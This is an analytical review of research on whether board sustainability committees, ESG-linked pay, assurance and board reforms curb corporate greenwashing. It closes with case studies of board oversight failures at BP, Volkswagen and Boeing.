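The clearest contradiction in this research is between a 2022 study by Gull and colleagues and a 2024 study, with the same lead author, of environmental decoupling in 37 countries. Rennes School of Business summarises the 2024 study.

| Committee feature | 2022 study: overall ESG gap | 2024 study: environmental gap |
|---|---|---|
| More members | Less decoupling (gap 0.3 points lower per member) | More decoupling |
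| Longer service | Less decoupling (gap 0.2 points lower per year) | More decoupling |
| More independent members | Less decoupling | Less decoupling |
| More women | No clear effect | Less decoupling |

Directors who serve for a long time learn the business and are harder to mislead, but they also grow close to the managers they oversee, which is why the British code has a nine-year test. Most committee members in the 2022 study were well short of that limit.

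The two studies may have treated the sign of the gap differently, which could partly explain the contradiction, but two pieces of evidence count against this. Most gaps in the 2022 data were negative, so a lower gap was usually further from zero. If the 2024 study measured distance from zero, the same effect of a larger committee would appear to reduce decoupling in one study and increase it in the other. But that should also have reversed the results for independent members and for having a committee, and it did not. Rennes School of Business also describes decoupling as disclosure in excess of performance, which suggests that the 2024 study kept the sign.

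The 2024 study's narrower subject could also matter. A larger committee might press for more environmental reporting but influence social and governance matters mostly through policies, which raise the performance rating. The company's environmental gap would then widen while its overall gap narrowed. Neither study tested this.

The simplest explanation is that the effects are small and depend on which other variables the model includes. In the 2022 data, the plain correlation between committee size and the gap was slightly positive, at 0.06. The relationship became negative only with controls for company size, board size and other characteristics. Large companies have both larger committees and higher gap scores, so a modest change in how a study handles company size could reverse the result. This explanation works less well for length of service, which was negatively correlated with the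 gap even without controls.

Gull and colleagues recommended in 2022 that boards treat committee size as essential and minimize turnover. The 2024 results would support nearly the opposite advice, so neither recommendation is well supported. Results for independent members are favorable in both studies, but the studies share a lead author and cover many of the same years, and the 2022 effect is very small.

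### Pay

Directors can monitor managers or change their incentives. An executive whose bonus depends on environmental results gains from achieving them, not only from appearing to achieve them.

*Aligning Pay With Purpose* (2025), by Eliwa, Saleh and Ahmed, is the largest test. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study used 36,055 observations from 40 countries between 2005 and 2023 and found significantly less decoupling at companies that tied executive pay to ESG targets. The original article recommends combining such pay with other governance mechanisms to limit symbolic compliance.

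The target an ESG bonus rewards probably matters more than whether the bonus exists. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive earns a bonus for publishing a climate plan and raising the company's ESG rating. The chief executive could do both without cutting any emissions, and a higher performance rating would automatically shrink a positive gap score. A bonus for independently verified cuts in solvent emissions would be much harder to earn through disclosure alone. A study that records only whether pay is linked to ESG can't distinguish between these bonuses.

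Morrison and colleagues found that, across 22 European countries, higher executive pay was associated with better processes for managing greenhouse gases but had no significant relation to emissions. They also found that combining executive pay with a board that integrates sustainability may produce a "legitimacy gap", meaning that environmental performance falls short of what society expects. The study looked at executive pay in general, so it is weak evidence about bonuses for cutting emissions.

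In the interview study by Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho, companies with environmental incentives did somewhat better at preventing pollution, which gives a little support to such bonuses. Gull and colleagues cite Berrone and Gomez-Mejia's 2009 article on environmental performance and executive pay to support the sceptical view that companies under heavy scrutiny may set up committees for show.

### Outside assurance

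Outside assurance could make up for a committee's lack of time and expertise. Four directors meeting quarterly cannot trace an emissions total back to the fuel invoices, but an assurance firm can do so for a sample of sites.

Researchers have mostly asked whether committees lead companies to buy assurance, and their findings conflict. In a 2015 study with 912 American observations, Peters and Romi found no relation between having an environmental committee and assurance. Meqbel and colleagues report that Peters and Romi also found no effect from the committee's independence or how often it met. Martínez-Ferrero and García-Sánchez found in 2017 that more frequent meetings were associated with more assurance.

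Neither study shows whether assured companies exaggerate less. Comparing their gap scores with other companies' would not answer the question, because more honest reporting can worsen the score. Tracking how often companies correct a published figure after their first audit, and in which direction, would be more useful.

### Investors and the public

Keresztúri, Berlinger and Lublóy, in *Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement* (2024), tested both directors and outside monitors as checks on greenwashing at 1,218 large and medium-sized companies in 23 developed markets from 2008 to 2020. They counted a company as greenwashing if its Refinitiv environmental score improved while it was responsible for severe environmental damage, such as a fire or a release of hazardous material. They included only incidents for which a court or regulator had established the company's responsibility.

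About 7% of the companies, or roughly 85, met this test at least once, but in the energy sector the share was above 40%. Greenwashing was significantly less likely where more directors were independent, where investors paid the company more attention, and where the public in its home country was more aware of environmental issues. Public awareness mattered most in energy, utilities and materials.

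Keresztúri and colleagues' result for independent directors contradicts that of Ghitti and colleagues, who also combined a Refinitiv rating with environmental wrongdoing but found more greenwashing at companies with independent boards. The results may differ because the teams used the rating differently. Ghitti and colleagues counted a company as a greenwasher only if its rating was above the industry median, which companies with independent boards may reach more easily for reasons unrelated to exaggeration. Keresztúri and colleagues instead required the rating to have improved, so a company with a permanently high rating was no more likely to count as a greenwasher. The countries studied also differ.

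The incident measure may capture severe accidents more than misleading claims. Refinitiv's scores are relative, so many companies improve in any given year while others slip. A refinery that has a serious fire in a year when its score happens to rise counts as a greenwasher, whatever it told the public. Independent directors may simply sit on the boards of companies that have fewer such accidents. Keresztúri and colleagues acknowledge the measure's gaps, including routine carbon emissions, concealed incidents and cases where the company escapes legal responsibility.

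Qiu's result for companies followed by many analysts suggests that outside attention does not always help. People who can vote against directors or stop buying the product may be a better check than people who mainly read the reports.

### What the databases leave out

These studies use the committee features that companies publish and data providers collect: names, roles, appointment dates and number of meetings. The databases do not show whether a committee has a budget, can question staff without going through an executive, or can refuse to approve a report. Two committees of four independent directors that meet quarterly look identical in the data, even if one receives the finished report the day before publication and the other receives a draft a month ahead, along with money to hire an engineer to test the figures.

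Some information about committees' powers is public, in charters such as those of Evolution Mining and Santos. Researchers could score several hundred charters on whether they give committees access, money and the right to refuse, then test whether these powers predict misleading claims better than headcounts do.

A committee's charter shows only what the committee may do. A director with the right to question plant managers, for example, may never have done so. The best evidence of what the committee actually did would be a comparison of the draft reports it received with the published versions, but outsiders usually see the drafts only when a court or an official inquiry obtains them.

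## What forced board reforms show about cause and effect

Selection is a problem for nearly all the results so far on independent directors and committees, whatever their direction, because companies that choose a committee may already differ from those that do not.

Suppose campaigners accuse Larkfield, the hypothetical paint maker, of polluting a river, and the board responds by setting up a sustainability committee. In the same year, a large customer switches to water-based paint and the plant manager replaces a worn-out boiler. Three years later, Larkfield's emissions are 15% lower. The committee may have done nothing to reduce them, but a researcher who knows only its starting date and the emissions totals will see that emissions fell after it was set up. Selection can also hide a good committee's effect. If Larkfield had set one up because it was about to open a second plant, its emissions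 would have risen even if the committee had made the new plant much cleaner.

Boards seem to set up committees in response to particular problems. Chu, Li and Zou (2025) found in *Corporate Social Responsibility Committee* that companies dissolved about one committee in six, often because they had dealt with the problem that led them to create it.

### What the usual remedies assume

Researchers who use matching compare what happens to each company that sets up a committee with what happens to a similar company that doesn't. Matching accounts only for differences they have measured. If no database records the campaign against Larkfield, they will pair Larkfield with a paint maker of the same size and profitability that nobody is criticising.

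Comparing each company with itself over time assumes that nothing else relevant changed when the committee arrived, and Larkfield's new boiler breaks that assumption.

A dynamic panel model controls for the previous year's emissions. Lasting features of the company also influence that figure, so researchers usually replace it with a prediction based on older emissions figures. This works only if the older figures have no separate influence on today's emissions and unexplained shocks do not carry over from one year to the next. A campaign that lasts several years violates the second condition. In the 35-country study, the link between committees and higher emissions disappeared in a dynamic model, but that result may have the same problem.

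An instrument must make a company more likely to have a committee and have no other link to its emissions. Randomly choosing which companies must set up a committee would be ideal. Researchers often use the share of other companies in the industry that have one, because boards copy their peers and a rival's committee should not otherwise affect the company's own emissions.

Boards copy their peers. Chu and colleagues found that when the share of companies with a committee in a company's country and industry rose by ten percentage points, that company's chance of having one the next year rose by about 1.7 points.

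The other half of the argument is much weaker, because peers set up committees for reasons that affect the whole industry. If a tougher solvent law prompts half of all paint makers to set up a committee and forces all of them to use less solvent, an estimate based on this instrument will attribute the law's effect to the committees. If the industry average includes the company itself, the original selection problem also affects the estimate.

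Chu and colleagues did not use the peer share as an instrument, but their figures allow a rough check. When the share rose by ten points, a company's reported emissions the next year were about 4% higher, even after they controlled for its own committee. With a single instrument, the estimated effect of a committee is:

Effect = (change in log emissions per unit of peer share) ÷ (change in the chance of a committee per unit of peer share) = 0.37 ÷ 0.166 ≈ 2.2

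On a log scale, 2.2 means that setting up a committee multiplies a company's emissions by about nine. This is absurd, so the peer share must be connected to emissions other than through committees. The two figures come from different samples because few companies report their emissions, but a better-matched sample seems unlikely to bring the estimate down to a believable size.

### Before and after a voluntary committee

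The study by Chu and colleagues is a working paper from the Financial Markets Group at the London School of Economics, also circulated by the European Corporate Governance Institute. It covers 18,643 listed companies from 2002 to 2018. The researchers identified sustainability committees by searching for relevant words in the names of board committees, and about 9% of their 137,227 observations had one.

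They used individual items, such as tonnes of emissions, instead of ESG ratings because those ratings usually take board features into account. They state that Refinitiv uses information on CSR committees in its governance rating, which was unclear from LSEG's published list of metrics.

Committees were most common in heavily polluting industries. About 25% of observations in utilities had one, and 21% in oil, gas and coal, compared with 2.5% in business equipment. This supports the suspicion that the 35-country study linked committees to higher emissions partly because heavy emitters were more likely to set them up.

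Companies were also more likely to have a committee when they had large boards with many other committees, or directors who sat on other boards that had one. Committees were more common where institutions from countries with strong labour laws held more of the shares, and generally less common where other institutions held more. The researchers treat strong labour laws in an institution's home country as a sign of social concern. National laws requiring CSR reports had a small positive effect. There is weak evidence that companies set up committees after their profits fell, perhaps, the researchers suggest, to appease investors.

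To estimate what happened next, they compared each company with itself over time, adjusting for worldwide changes from year to year and for features such as size, profitability and board independence. They then repeated the comparison on companies matched within the same country and industry, once by their estimated probability of setting up a committee and once by the overall similarity of their characteristics.

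| Comparison | Emissions one year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | −1% | −6% | −8%* |
| Matched on probability | −4% | −8%* | −10%* |
| Matched on similarity | −2% | −6% | −7% |
| Environmentally sensitive industries | −9% | −13%* | −14%* |
| Other industries | +5% | 0% | −4% |

An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level. Chu and colleagues give the main result for the third year as 8.8% because they read the logarithm directly as a percentage. Its confidence interval runs from about 1% to 15% lower emissions.

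The agency account would predict this delay. Within a year, companies also made small changes to how they managed these matters. On average they added about a fifth of a policy from a list of 18 and a quarter of an initiative from a list of 17, and they were more likely to link executives' pay to sustainability. Employee injuries were 5–8% lower in each of the three years. Chu and colleagues call committees "substantive" because companies changed their practices first and their emissions fell afterwards.

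Fuller reporting cannot easily explain the fall in reported emissions, because it would raise the total. Companies' reported emissions were about 5–6% higher in the two years after a country introduced mandatory CSR reporting, although the evidence is weak. If committees have a similar effect on reporting, the true fall in emissions may be larger than the estimate.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. The matching variables include company size, ownership and board features but not past emissions or public criticism, so Larkfield's match would still be a company without a river campaign. Chu and colleagues also do not report whether emissions at the two groups were moving in parallel before the committees were set up. If companies that later set up a committee were already cutting emissions faster, the study would attribute that existing trend to the committee.

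The larger fall in environmentally sensitive industries fits both explanations. A committee has more to work on at a chemicals company than at a software company, but regulators and customers also put more pressure on the chemicals company. The emissions results are based on about 13% of the observations because most companies did not report emissions.

Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect, and that a committee may be one part of a wider strategy to become more sustainable. The same companies might have made the same cuts without a committee. The evidence still counts against the simplest version of the legitimacy account, in which companies set up a committee and carry on as before.

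### American companies forced to add independent directors

A cleaner comparison needs companies that were forced to change their boards. After the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Many companies already had one, and the rest had to change.

Researchers can use this to make a difference-in-differences comparison, subtracting the change at companies that did not have to act from the change at companies that did. Suppose environmental spending would have risen by 5% in both groups without the rule. If it rises by only 2% at the companies that had to add outsiders, the estimated effect of the rule is −3 percentage points. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

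In *How do independent directors view corporate social responsibility (CSR)?*, Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and colleagues (2020) found that companies that had to make their boards more independent cut their CSR activity significantly compared with companies that did not. They conclude that independent directors view CSR unfavourably.

Lu and Shi (2020), in *The Dark side of Independent Boards, the Case of Corporate Social Responsibility*, similarly conclude that independent boards raise shareholder value but sacrifice social responsibility, which they attribute to short-sighted boards. Employees and consumers lost out, particularly at companies with many competitors or many analysts following them. The abstract does not name a reform or other outside event that caused the differences in independence, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than one that uses the listing rules. It also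 concerns employees and consumers more than the environment.

Both studies fit the earlier doubt about the agency account, that directors loyal to shareholders may have little reason to spend money on the environment. Similarly, Chu and colleagues found in passing that when a company's board became ten percentage points more independent, its reported emissions were about 1.4% higher the next year.

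Even the listing rules were not a randomized experiment, though, because companies with few outside directors in 2002 had chosen their boards too. Some may have had insiders because the chief executive wanted to avoid oversight, and others because the business was hard for outsiders to understand. Economists still argue over which was more common, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes clean evidence on the average effect of requiring independent boards as "limited and contested". Sarbanes–Oxley also changed many other requirements for companies. If compliance cost more at companies with weaker governance, they may have cut their CSR budgets to pay for it, regardless of what their new directors thought.

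A company can also cut its CSR activity without greenwashing more. One that stops sponsoring tree-planting days and drops the photographs from its annual report may be reporting more honestly.

### Board reforms in 34 countries

Many other governments and exchanges reformed boards around the same time. *Corporate Governance Reforms Around the World*, a working paper, examines the effects at 3,514 non-financial companies in 34 countries between 2002 and 2011. The reforms typically called for more independent directors, more independent audit committees and auditors, or separate people as chair and chief executive. Fifteen countries carried out their reforms during the period. The others had done so earlier and served as the comparison group.

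The researchers averaged each company's Asset4 environmental and social scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among companies with data from both before and after, the average rose from 0.487 to 0.600 in the 15 countries and from 0.654 to 0.721 in the comparison group. The difference between the two rises is about 0.045, but it falls to 0.021, or two points on a 100-point scale, after controlling for company characteristics and comparing each company with itself. The environmental and social scores each rose significantly, and the effect appeared in the second year after a reform and lasted.

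The result held when the researchers matched companies across countries, included only companies present both before and after a reform, or left out American companies. In a placebo test, they assigned false reform dates to countries and found no change after those dates.

It is much less certain that the two groups were on parallel paths before the reforms. The data begin in 2002, and the United States, France and Singapore reformed in 2003, so those countries have only one earlier year of data, too little to show a trend. American companies supply about half of the observations in the reforming group. Companies in reforming countries also started with lower scores and so had more room to improve. However, if reforms keep raising scores for years, the comparison countries were still benefiting from their own earlier reforms, which would make the estimate too low.

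Countries with binding rules saw a larger increase than countries that let companies explain why they did not comply. The published version, *Board reforms around the world*, reports that the countries with binding rules tended to account for the whole result. This is reasonable, because a company that can explain why it did not comply does not really have to change its board. But only five of the 15 reforming countries had binding rules, and those five may also have differed in other ways.

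The 34-country result seems to contradict Chintrakarn and colleagues, who found less CSR activity at American companies that had to add independent directors. But Chintrakarn and colleagues compared American companies with each other, while the 34-country study compares companies in a reforming country, including those that already met the new standard, with companies abroad. The results could both be true if stricter audits or more attentive investors raised scores across the whole American market, but raised them less at the companies that had to add independent directors. The 34-country result is therefore better evidence about packages of governance reform than about independent directors.

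### Giving shareholders more power over directors

In *Renewable Governance*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2019) tested whether it matters how easily a board can change its members, using data up to 2015 on 3,297 companies in 41 countries. They looked at two kinds of change, which they call board renewal.

One change is majority voting. Under the older plurality rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so a candidate with no opponent can win with a single vote. Majority voting requires a director to win more than half of the votes cast, so dissatisfied shareholders can reject a director even when nobody else is standing. The other change is appointing a woman to a board, which Dyck and colleagues use as a sign that the board has chosen, or been forced, to look beyond its usual circle.

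The study measured environmental performance with both Asset4's own score and an equally weighted average of its items. In ordinary comparisons, performance on Asset4's score was 7% higher with majority voting and 14% higher with a female director. Each additional traditional good-governance feature, such as a majority of independent directors, was associated with an increase of only 3%.

They then looked at companies that made these changes under outside pressure, comparing them with similar companies that faced none. Dyck and colleagues drew on changes in Canada and France in the version they published in 2022. In the 2019 paper, the estimates were:

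| Change made under pressure | Asset4 score | Equally weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 10% higher | 9% higher |
| One or more women added | 8% higher | 5% higher |

The results for family companies make the voting explanation more convincing. Families controlled 23% of the companies in the sample, and majority voting made no difference at these companies. A majority rule does not threaten a family with enough votes to elect whomever it wants, so an effect there would have suggested another cause. Adding a woman to the board, however, was associated with better performance at family companies. Dyck and colleagues cannot say whether this is because new directors disturb a settled group, bring different skills or care more about the environment.

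If these estimates are right, the power to remove directors may matter more than whether they count as independent. That would fit Qiu's American study, where large shareholders seemed to be a better check than analysts. But the outcome is again a score, and Asset4's environmental items mix commitments with results such as whether emissions relative to sales are below the industry median.

### Committees required by law

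Two countries in Chu and colleagues' data required some companies to set up a committee. India's Companies Act 2013 requires companies above certain financial thresholds to have a CSR committee that recommends, reviews and monitors their CSR policies and spending. At listed companies, the committee must have at least three directors, one of them independent. South Africa's Companies Act 2008 requires a "social and ethics committee" at listed and state-owned companies and at others with a high enough public interest score. It does not require the committee to be part of the board.

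These laws partly solve the selection problem, because companies could not choose whether to have a committee. Chu and colleagues compared the mandated committees with voluntary ones elsewhere, excluding Indian and South African companies that had set up a committee before the law required it.

| Committees | Emissions one year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, other countries | −1% | −5% | −8%* |
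| Required, India and South Africa | −8% | −10% | −4% |

None of the results for mandatory committees is statistically significant. Chu and colleagues conclude that these committees are ineffective on average, but add that other features of the two countries might explain the result. They argue that companies that weigh the costs and still choose to set up a committee are likely to be serious about it, unlike companies that only obey a law.

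The emissions figures do not support that contrast. The estimated fall in the first two years was larger at companies with a required committee, and the difference between the two groups is not significant in any year. The estimates for required committees are very imprecise because they are based on fewer than 1,000 observations. For the third year, the data are compatible with anything from 15% lower to 8% higher emissions. Finding no significant effect in so small a group is weak evidence that there is none. The contrast is clearer for employee injuries, which were significantly worse in the third year with a required committee than with a voluntary one, though even there the required committees had no clear effect of their own.

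India is also an imperfect test of whether committees check environmental claims. The Act makes the committee responsible for recommending and monitoring CSR spending, and under the same law, companies are expected to spend at least 2% of their average profits on CSR projects. A committee could do that job well by choosing good schools and clinics to fund, without examining the company's environmental impact or its claims about it.

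Researchers could compare the emissions of companies just above and just below the financial thresholds, before and after 2014. This would be a better design than comparing India with the rest of the world, because only the companies above a threshold must set up a committee and the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Researchers would have to check that companies had not held down their reported profits to escape the law, and they could not easily separate the committee's effect from that of the compulsory spending.

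### The gap itself

None of these studies of forced change identifies an effect on the gap between companies' claims and their performance. They measure CSR activity, environmental scores, injuries or emissions, and mostly do not examine the claims.

The 34-country study comes closest because the researchers also checked whether companies published a separate CSR report, followed the GRI standards, paid for outside assurance and included CSR information in their financial reports. None of these practices changed after the reforms, while the performance score rose by two points. If disclosure scores also stayed the same, companies in reforming countries would have moved about two points lower on the simple gap score.

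That condition may not hold. The four practices are yes-or-no items, so a company could fill the same report with far more flattering material and those items would not change. The performance score is also the Asset4 rating that Ghitti and colleagues treat as a company's claim, so the same reform would count as an increase in greenwashing on their measure. The reform study obtained similar results with a score based on policies, monitoring and other commitments to CSR, so part of the improvement may consist of promises.

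A direct test would need a reform that was mandatory for some companies but not for a comparison group, with separate measures of claims and conduct before and after. Governments have introduced few such reforms. Chu and colleagues note, for example, that the Council of the European Union rejected a proposal to make directors responsible for overseeing environmental and human rights checks. Under recent European reporting standards, companies only have to describe how their boards oversee sustainability. The Indian thresholds probably offer the best available test, if researchers compare the emissions claims of companies on either side of the line with independently verified figures.

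## How boards failed at BP, Volkswagen and Boeing

None of the regressions so far could show what managers told the directors or how the directors responded. Some of this is public for BP, Volkswagen and Boeing, because courts, official investigators or the company itself examined a disaster or scandal at each.

These three failures can show where a board's checks broke down, but not how often boards succeed, since an accident that a committee prevents rarely leads to an inquiry. Only Volkswagen's case is greenwashing in the strict sense. BP and Boeing mainly overstated how safe their operations or products were, but a board checks safety claims in much the same way as environmental ones, by comparing them with what happens in the plants.

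### BP: a committee that watched the refineries

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP already had a board committee for ethics and the environment, and managers had sent it yearly reports on health, safety and environmental matters since 1999. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined how BP had overseen its refineries.

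One weakness in BP's reporting was that managers combined the refineries' data at each level, so the head of the refining business no longer saw separate figures for each site. BP also judged its refineries mainly by injury rates. These reflect personal safety, such as falls and burns, but are a poor measure of process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the pipes and tanks. A refinery can have few injuries for years while its alarms and relief valves deteriorate.

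The Baker Panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. It judged the board by best practice rather than by its legal duties, and concluded that the board had not made sure that managers ran an effective system. It asked the board to:

- set goals for process safety and monitor it with both leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, and lagging ones, such as leaks;
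- hire an independent monitor to report to it every year for at least five years;
- report publicly on BP's progress.

In March 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, also recommended that BP appoint another non-executive director with expertise in refining and process safety and put that person on the committee, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. A few weeks earlier, BP's chairman, Peter Sutherland, had told shareholders that he remained confident in all the board's committees, as Occupational Health & Safety reported in *BP Chairman Vows Improvement, Backs Safety Committee* (2007).

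BP did not appoint such a director before 2010. It did hire Duane Wilson, a member of the Baker Panel, as the independent monitor and set up an executive committee on operational risk. It also began sending directors a quarterly set of safety indicators, known as the Orange Book, and widened the role of the board committee, which had by then become the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee.

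BP described the committee's work in its annual report for 2009. All the members were non-executive directors. Sir William Castell was the chair, and the other members were Antony Burgmans, Cynthia Carroll and Erroll Davis. Paul Anderson joined in February 2010, shortly before Davis was due to retire. The committee met seven times in 2009, well above the median in Meqbel and colleagues' international sample. It could take outside advice whenever it wanted, and it ended each meeting with a session without executives.

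The committee's mandate covered BP's significant non-financial risks and the controls on them. It also had an explicit duty to review what BP planned to tell shareholders about its environmental, safety and ethical performance, and to recommend whether the board should publish it.

During 2009 the committee reviewed safety data from across the company, internal audit findings, disputes with the American workplace safety regulator (OSHA), a fatal helicopter crash in the North Sea, the tanker fleet, BP's social policies in Azerbaijan, security and plans for a pandemic. Wilson reported at five of its meetings, but his job was to monitor the five American refineries. Deepwater drilling does not appear in BP's account of the committee's year, although the head of exploration and production attended to report on his business. The directors seem to have concentrated on the part of BP where the last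 disaster had happened.

The directors heard conflicting reports even about the refineries. In March 2009 Wilson concluded that BP was making good progress. In September OSHA warned of "systemic deviations" from industry standards, and its inspectors found 439 "willful" violations at Texas City that year. BP briefed the committee on its problems with OSHA, yet the committee told shareholders in the annual report that it received enough information to be assured of managers' commitment to safe operations.

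On 20 April 2010, less than two months after BP's directors approved that report, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and the oil spill was the largest at sea in American history.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) examines what BP had told its shareholders before the accident. In BP's 2009 report, the chief executive, Tony Hayward, wrote that safety was the company's first priority, that the rate of recordable injuries had fallen by 20%, and that major incidents in refining and marketing had fallen by 90% since 2005. These claims may have been true, but BP did not give the number of major incidents, compare it with other companies' figures or publish any leading indicators of process safety. The figure for refining and marketing also did not cover drilling.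 The CSB accepts that BP met the legal requirements for disclosure.

A committee responsible for reviewing this material could have asked "90% of what?" and insisted on printing the answer. It is not known whether any member did. A disclosure score would not reveal the problem either, because BP reported a great deal about safety, but much of it concerned the wrong kind of safety.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board emphasizes the directors' lack of relevant expertise. At the time of the blowout, none of BP's independent directors had a background in refining and process safety, and no independent member of the committee had worked in offshore drilling. Directors without this experience depend on the company's own staff to point out gaps in the figures. Hayward led management's reporting at all seven of the committee's meetings in 2009, so he presented much of the evidence to the committee that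 was judging his performance.

Anderson's experience partly qualifies this criticism. According to BP, he had run the mining and energy group BHP Billiton and two American energy companies, and had been a director of the oil producer Kerr-McGee and the oilfield services company Baker Hughes. But he had been on the committee for only about two months. The CSB suggests only that a drilling expert might have made a difference. In May 2016, five weeks after the date on its Macondo report, it closed its 2007 recommendation as met by acceptable alternative means, noting that BP had since added several directors with relevant expertise.

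Transocean, which owned and operated the rig, also had a board committee for health, safety and the environment. It met once in 2010, while the audit committee met 17 times. Safety counted for 20% of the company's bonus formula and financial results for 70%. The compensation committee, not the safety committee, chose the safety measures, which mainly tracked personal injuries and dropped objects. Transocean could therefore announce bonuses for its "best year in safety" in the same year it lost the rig and eleven people died.

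### Volkswagen: directors with other loyalties

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the United States as clean. Software in the engines turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected an official emissions test and reduced them on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced this on 18 September 2015. A few days earlier, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index had named Volkswagen the leader among carmakers.

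German companies have two boards. The management board runs the company, and the supervisory board appoints, monitors and can dismiss the managers. Nobody may sit on both at once, so every member of Volkswagen's supervisory board would count as independent under Gull and colleagues' loose rule.

Far fewer members count as independent under stricter tests. Employees and their unions held ten of the 20 seats, and most of those ten members worked for Volkswagen, which would fail them on the American test. The other ten members represented shareholders. Most belonged to the Porsche and Piëch families, who controlled just over half the votes, or represented the German state of Lower Saxony, which held 20%, or Qatar, which held 17%. The British code treats representing a significant shareholder as a threat to independence. That leaves at most one independent member, a Swedish banker.

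These members had the power to challenge management and reasons to use it, but also reasons not to. The families had a fortune at stake, the employee representatives and the state wanted to protect jobs in Germany, and rapid sales growth was good for both the fortune and the jobs. None had an obvious interest in asking why Volkswagen's diesels met American emissions limits so cheaply. The board had standing committees for executive matters, nominations, mediation and audit, but none for the environment.

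What Volkswagen's supervisory board knew is still disputed. Warnings about the engines had reached at least the post of the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, a year or more before the scandal. Fortune (2016) described a German newspaper report, unconfirmed at the time, of a memo warning him that American regulators would probably check for a "defeat device", the legal term that covers software for cheating emissions tests. Volkswagen later acknowledged that a memo about the American emissions findings had gone into Winterkorn's weekend post in May 2014, but could not establish whether he had read it.

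Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue* states the company's position that the management board did not expect the EPA's notice. Defending itself against a later charge of market manipulation, Volkswagen added that its American lawyers had estimated the likely cost at well below the level that would have required an announcement to investors. If managers believed this, they would also have seen little reason to alarm the supervisory board.

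Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the supervisory board until April 2015, claimed that he had warned leading members of the board months before the scandal broke. The board rejected this, stating that the law firm Jones Day had examined his account closely and found no evidence to support it, according to Green Car Reports. Piëch had left after losing a struggle to remove Winterkorn, so he had a motive to embarrass his former colleagues. But Volkswagen had hired Jones Day, and Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue* explains that a special committee of the supervisory board coordinated the company's response to the scandal. Volkswagen never published the firm's full findings, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

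The board's later actions are better documented. On 23 September 2015, five days after the EPA's notice, the leaders of Volkswagen's supervisory board met to discuss the manipulation and stated that Winterkorn had known nothing about it. They can hardly have investigated by then. According to Volkswagen, the supervisory board concluded in 2021, after a review of more than 65 petabytes of data, that he had breached his duties from 27 July 2015 by failing to find out promptly what the software did and to make sure that the company answered the American authorities truthfully. Both statements can be true, because a chief executive can be ignorant of a fraud and still be at fault for not asking.

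KHL's *Volkswagen seeks damages from ex-CEO* (2021) reports that the 2021 review covered everyone who had served on the management board in the relevant period. The review did not cover the supervisory board, which had commissioned it. Hans Dieter Pötsch, the finance chief when the scandal broke, had meanwhile become chairman of the supervisory board. Prosecutors charged him, Winterkorn and Herbert Diess, by then chief executive, with market manipulation. The case against Pötsch and Diess ended in 2020 with a payment of €9 million and no finding of guilt. An American or British test would have barred Pötsch from counting as independent for years.

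### The duty to monitor in Delaware

Many large American companies, including Boeing, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware judges decide what their directors owe to shareholders, including a duty of oversight. The law firm Weil (2021) explains that lawsuits over this duty are called Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about a health care company. Shareholders can win by showing either that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or that directors had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings.

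Suppose Larkfield, the paint maker, were a Delaware company whose solvent vapours could explode. Its directors would breach the duty if they never arranged to hear about vapour levels, or if they received a report that the alarms had failed and deliberately did nothing. An explosion or a poor choice of monitoring system would not by itself be a breach, because the directors must have acted in bad faith. That is why judges have called a claim for breach possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

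Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf usually lose early, because the right to bring such a case normally belongs to the board. To proceed, they must set out specific facts showing that so many directors face a substantial risk of liability that the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue.

The duty became more demanding in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because the board had no system for monitoring food safety, which the court called "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Judges later applied the same reasoning to a drug company and a car parts company, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*.

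### Boeing before and after its safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Between the crashes, Boeing publicly assured passengers that the MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown.

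Boeing's board looked excellent on formal measures. Every director except the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, counted as independent, though Muilenburg also chaired the board. The board had no safety committee, and the audit committee, which was responsible for risk, concentrated on financial matters.

Boeing's shareholders sued, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed most of the case to go ahead (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). Judge Morgan Zurn found that they had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, namely that the board had set up no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and had ignored warning signs between the first and the second (The D&O Diary, 2021). The shareholders said managers had no regular procedure for reporting on airplane safety to the directors. The directors held their first call about the Lion Air crash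 more than three weeks after it, and attendance was optional.

Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* adds that the claims against Boeing's officers failed, which left the directors, who had known less, facing the oversight claims. The ruling came before trial, at a stage when a judge assumes that well-supported allegations are true. Two months later the directors settled without admitting wrongdoing, for $237.5 million paid by their insurers, so they never had to answer the allegations at trial.

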